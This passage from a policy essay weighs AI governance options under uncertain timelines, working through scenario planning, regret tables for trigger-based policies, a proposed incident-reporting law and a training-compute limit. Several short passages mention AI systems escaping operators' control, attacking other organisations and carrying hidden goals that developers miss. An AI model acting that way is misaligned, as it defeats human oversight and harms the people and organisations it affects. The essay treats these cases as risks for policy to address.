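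Clarke and colleagues drew a diagram of 26 factors that affect the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, each with its own smaller diagram. An analyst can represent a policy as a change to one factor and trace its effects. Convergence Analysis likes being able to represent policies this way but thinks the method is fragile, because a diagram of causes and effects is unlikely to capture something so complex and new. It also estimates that people can reason through combinations of only about four to six factors without the help of such a diagram.

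Officials can still do a rough version of the computer search by hand, by taking a policy they like, looking for a plausible future in which it would do serious damage, and changing the policy until that future is tolerable. This would have helped Britain's health department, which left the slow scenarios out of its test. But the result depends heavily on the officials' imagination, which is the weakness the computer search was meant to correct.

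### Sorting policies by their sensitivity to timelines

Sarma and colleagues offer a method that needs no model. Language models wrote the draft, and the researchers had to correct wrong or invented references and claims stated more confidently than the sources allowed. They describe the result as a synthesis of published work, so its advice is a set of arguments to judge on their merits. Nobody has tested that advice on a model or a real policy.

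Sarma and colleagues' central recommendation is to use forecasts to structure scenarios. They want officials to prepare for early AGI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. The comparison works well for drawing up plans, which are cheap, but less well for buying ships, because a government then needs some idea of the odds.

They then separate policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which are based on the assumption that dangerous AI will come soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which is based on the opposite assumption.

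Governments also need to know what to wait for. The review distinguishes the moment when an AI ability first exists, usually inside a company, from the moment when people use it widely and the moment when it visibly changes society. Each area of policy responds to a different signal:

| Area of policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI demonstrates a dangerous ability, even before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists |
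| Research, talent and infrastructure | Continuously | These investments take years to pay off, and stopping and starting is expensive |
| Help for workers | When job losses, wages or productivity change measurably | Officials can fit the response to the damage |

The advice on workers doesn't hold if AI automates many kinds of office work at once, because new jobs might not appear in time for retraining to help. Sarma and colleagues also note that unemployment insurance, retraining schemes and portable benefits take years of legislation and administration. A government therefore has to build these systems before jobs are lost, even if it waits until then to spend most of the money.

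The advice on research and infrastructure is the least convincing. It holds on every timeline only if the goal is to keep the United States ahead in AI. In *AI 2027*, the race to stay ahead leads both countries to cut corners on safety, so more support for the American side could make the outcome worse. The review doesn't test its recommendation against such a future. A policy's robustness depends on people's goals as well as on what might happen, which is why the 2003 team used four measures of success.

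### Bland policies and missing futures

Critics often complain that a search for robust policies finds only policies that nobody opposes. Officials like the idea of such policies. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting at which two members of Congress and a group of experts discussed "no-regrets" steps for the US government. A government would probably say it supported expertise, monitoring and international forums anyway.

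The complaint is partly right. Evaluating AI systems makes them safer only if someone acts on the findings. If progress is fast, a government that has taken only the uncontroversial steps may understand the danger well but have no power to reduce it. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their recommended preparations might not be ready in time if AGI comes within a few years.

But the method can also produce specific policies. In the 2003 search, every fixed policy on the list failed, including the moderate one that had done well in three scenarios, and the final result was a policy with milestones, yearly adjustments and a cost limit. AI policies often come out vague because nobody has put figures on what they cost in each future. Without those figures, people can use robustness to justify almost anything. As Sarma and colleagues say, people can defend every extra safety measure by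 pointing to a possible catastrophe, while the harm from a bad rule, such as research that nobody starts, is hard to see. The threshold calculation offers some protection because the advocate must state the cost of being wrong.

A more serious problem is that a set of scenarios can't show that a policy is robust to a future outside the set. AI doesn't stop improving in any of GO-Science's 2026 scenarios, so they can't show whether a policy would be wasteful if it did. The RAND review also assumes that investment and progress will continue, and acknowledges that it doesn't develop a scenario of long stagnation. Its claims that a policy is robust therefore apply only to futures in which AI keeps advancing.

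Scenario exercises can miss futures that nobody imagined. Generating thousands of scenarios by computer helps, and so does asking outsiders to invent surprises, but neither removes the problem. A computer search can only vary the factors in its model. It is sensible for governments to prefer policies they can easily reverse, since an unforeseen future will then do less damage. However, some of the worst AI futures would leave no time to reverse anything.

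### Triggers that come too late

If a policy would be wasteful on a slow timeline and essential on a fast one, a government can prepare it now and bring it into force when AI reaches a stated point. Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking plans based on long timelines if AI either completes software projects of several weeks without help or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

They also warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and policy changed little each time. It is hard to predict which result will matter. Their own table of indicators, compiled early in 2026, put AI well below expert level on FrontierMath, a test that AI had nearly mastered by September.

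The same history can support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps policy stayed the same because no government had promised to act when AI passed those tests. Officials who have promised only a review can also hold it and then do nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to make cheap, reversible responses such as more frequent inspections automatic, and to require a new decision for expensive ones.

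Either kind of trigger may come too late. To see how much this matters, add a third option to the second example above, in which acting costs 15 if progress is slow. The government spends 1 on preparation and acts only when the trigger is met:

| | Slow progress | Fast progress, trigger in time | Fast progress, trigger too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 40 |
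| Prepare and act on a trigger | 1 | 14 | 41 |

Without the last column, preparing has the lowest worst regret, at 4, compared with 15 for acting now and 30 for waiting. With the last column, its worst regret rises to 31, and acting now becomes the best choice under the regret rule. A planner who forgot that triggers can fail would omit that column and choose to prepare, which is the wrong option by the planner's own rule.

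Using probabilities leads to a more moderate answer. If fast progress has a 20% chance, preparing does better on average than acting now even if the trigger never works, and better than waiting if the trigger works at least 19% of the time. If fast progress has a 50% chance, preparing does better than acting now only if the trigger works about 63% of the time or more. Triggers are therefore most attractive to people who think fast progress is unlikely but possible, while people who expect it need much more confidence that the government can notice and respond before they rely on one.

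The obvious remedy is to set the trigger earlier, but this causes more false alarms. Suppose an earlier trigger raises its chance of working from 50% to 80%, but also sets off the full policy needlessly in a fifth of slow futures, with an extra loss of 15 each time. The change is worthwhile only if fast progress has more than about a 27% chance. Deciding where to set the trigger therefore requires the same probability that the trigger was supposed to make unnecessary.

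Better monitoring can improve the odds of a correct warning without adding false alarms. Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI came in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time. The most useful indicators are probably inside AI companies, such as how much of their research AI already does. If only one company publishes such figures, it may help its competitors or attract regulators, so the review suggests industry agreements or government help in sharing them.

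### A duty to report incidents

The published scenarios can help a government considering a law on AI incidents. Suppose the law would require companies to tell a public office within three days if an AI system attacked another organisation, escaped its operators' control or helped someone commit a serious crime.

The cost would be small compared with the possible benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that the scheme cost £20 million a year and early warning of a serious incident would prevent £1 billion of harm. The scheme would pay for itself if such an incident had more than a 2% chance of happening each year. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an estimate below 2% for serious incidents in general would be hard to defend. It is harder to estimate how often a report would arrive in time to help.

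The case for the law does not depend on a date for AGI, and it holds in quite different futures. In Slow Burn, reports would help show which doubts about AI's reliability are justified. In Open Frontier, operators sometimes lose control of their systems, and other users would want to know. The law would help least in Take-Off, where the most advanced AI has hidden goals and its developers might not notice an incident. Even there, it would be unlikely to make matters worse.

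The scenarios are most useful for deciding what the law should say. Open Frontier's downloadable models are a reason for the law to cover users as well as developers, and OpenBrain's secrecy in *AI 2027* is a reason for it to cover unreleased systems. Officials can write both provisions without estimating how likely either scenario is.

Some policy choices need evidence from outside the scenarios. A low reporting threshold might overwhelm the office with trivial cases, and heavy fines might lead companies to hide serious ones. No AI scenario can show where to set the threshold, and the experience of industries that already report accidents is a better guide.

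### A limit on training compute

The effects of a law limiting the computing power used to train any one AI system depend far more on how AI develops. If AI progress is fast and larger training runs are the main cause, the limit might allow more time to make the systems safe. If progress is slow, it could hold back useful products and prevent little harm. If AI has stopped improving with scale, the limit might have almost no benefits or drawbacks.

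The limit could also fail in a fast future. Sarma and colleagues describe computing power as a crude measure, though an attractive one because officials can observe it fairly easily. The same amount of computing power can produce systems of very different ability, and companies may adjust their training to stay just below a threshold. Better methods would also weaken a fixed limit. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate), a system that needs eight times the limit today would need no more than the limit after three years.

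Other countries matter at least as much. The limit might work well under the agreement with China in *AI 2040*. In GO-Science's Take-Off, where countries hardly cooperate and China is close behind, an American limit might only change who builds the most dangerous system. Britain would have even less influence over the result, because foreign companies train the leading systems in most of these scenarios.

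All this raises the threshold for acting. In the second example, acting cost 15 if progress was slow and 10 if it was fast. Suppose the limit has only an even chance of working in a fast future, and that the total cost is 50 when it fails. The average cost of acting in a fast future is then 30, and the limit is worthwhile only if:

15 × (1 − p) + 30p < 40p

That requires a chance of fast progress above 60%, compared with one third when the limit was certain to work. A government would change the result more by reaching an agreement with other countries that made the limit more likely to work than by commissioning a slightly better forecast.

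A conclusion such as "slow AI down if it becomes dangerous" may hold across many scenarios, but a legislator would need a numerical threshold to write it into law. Setting that threshold would require estimates of how much computing power a dangerous system needs, how quickly that amount is falling, and how far other countries would comply. None of the six AI exercises provides all three estimates.

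The government could instead pass a law that allows it to impose a limit later if a stated condition is met. It could also immediately start a register of large computing centres, like the one in *AI 2040*. Officials who disagree about whether the chance of fast progress is 20% or 60% could still agree to start counting the chips in those centres.
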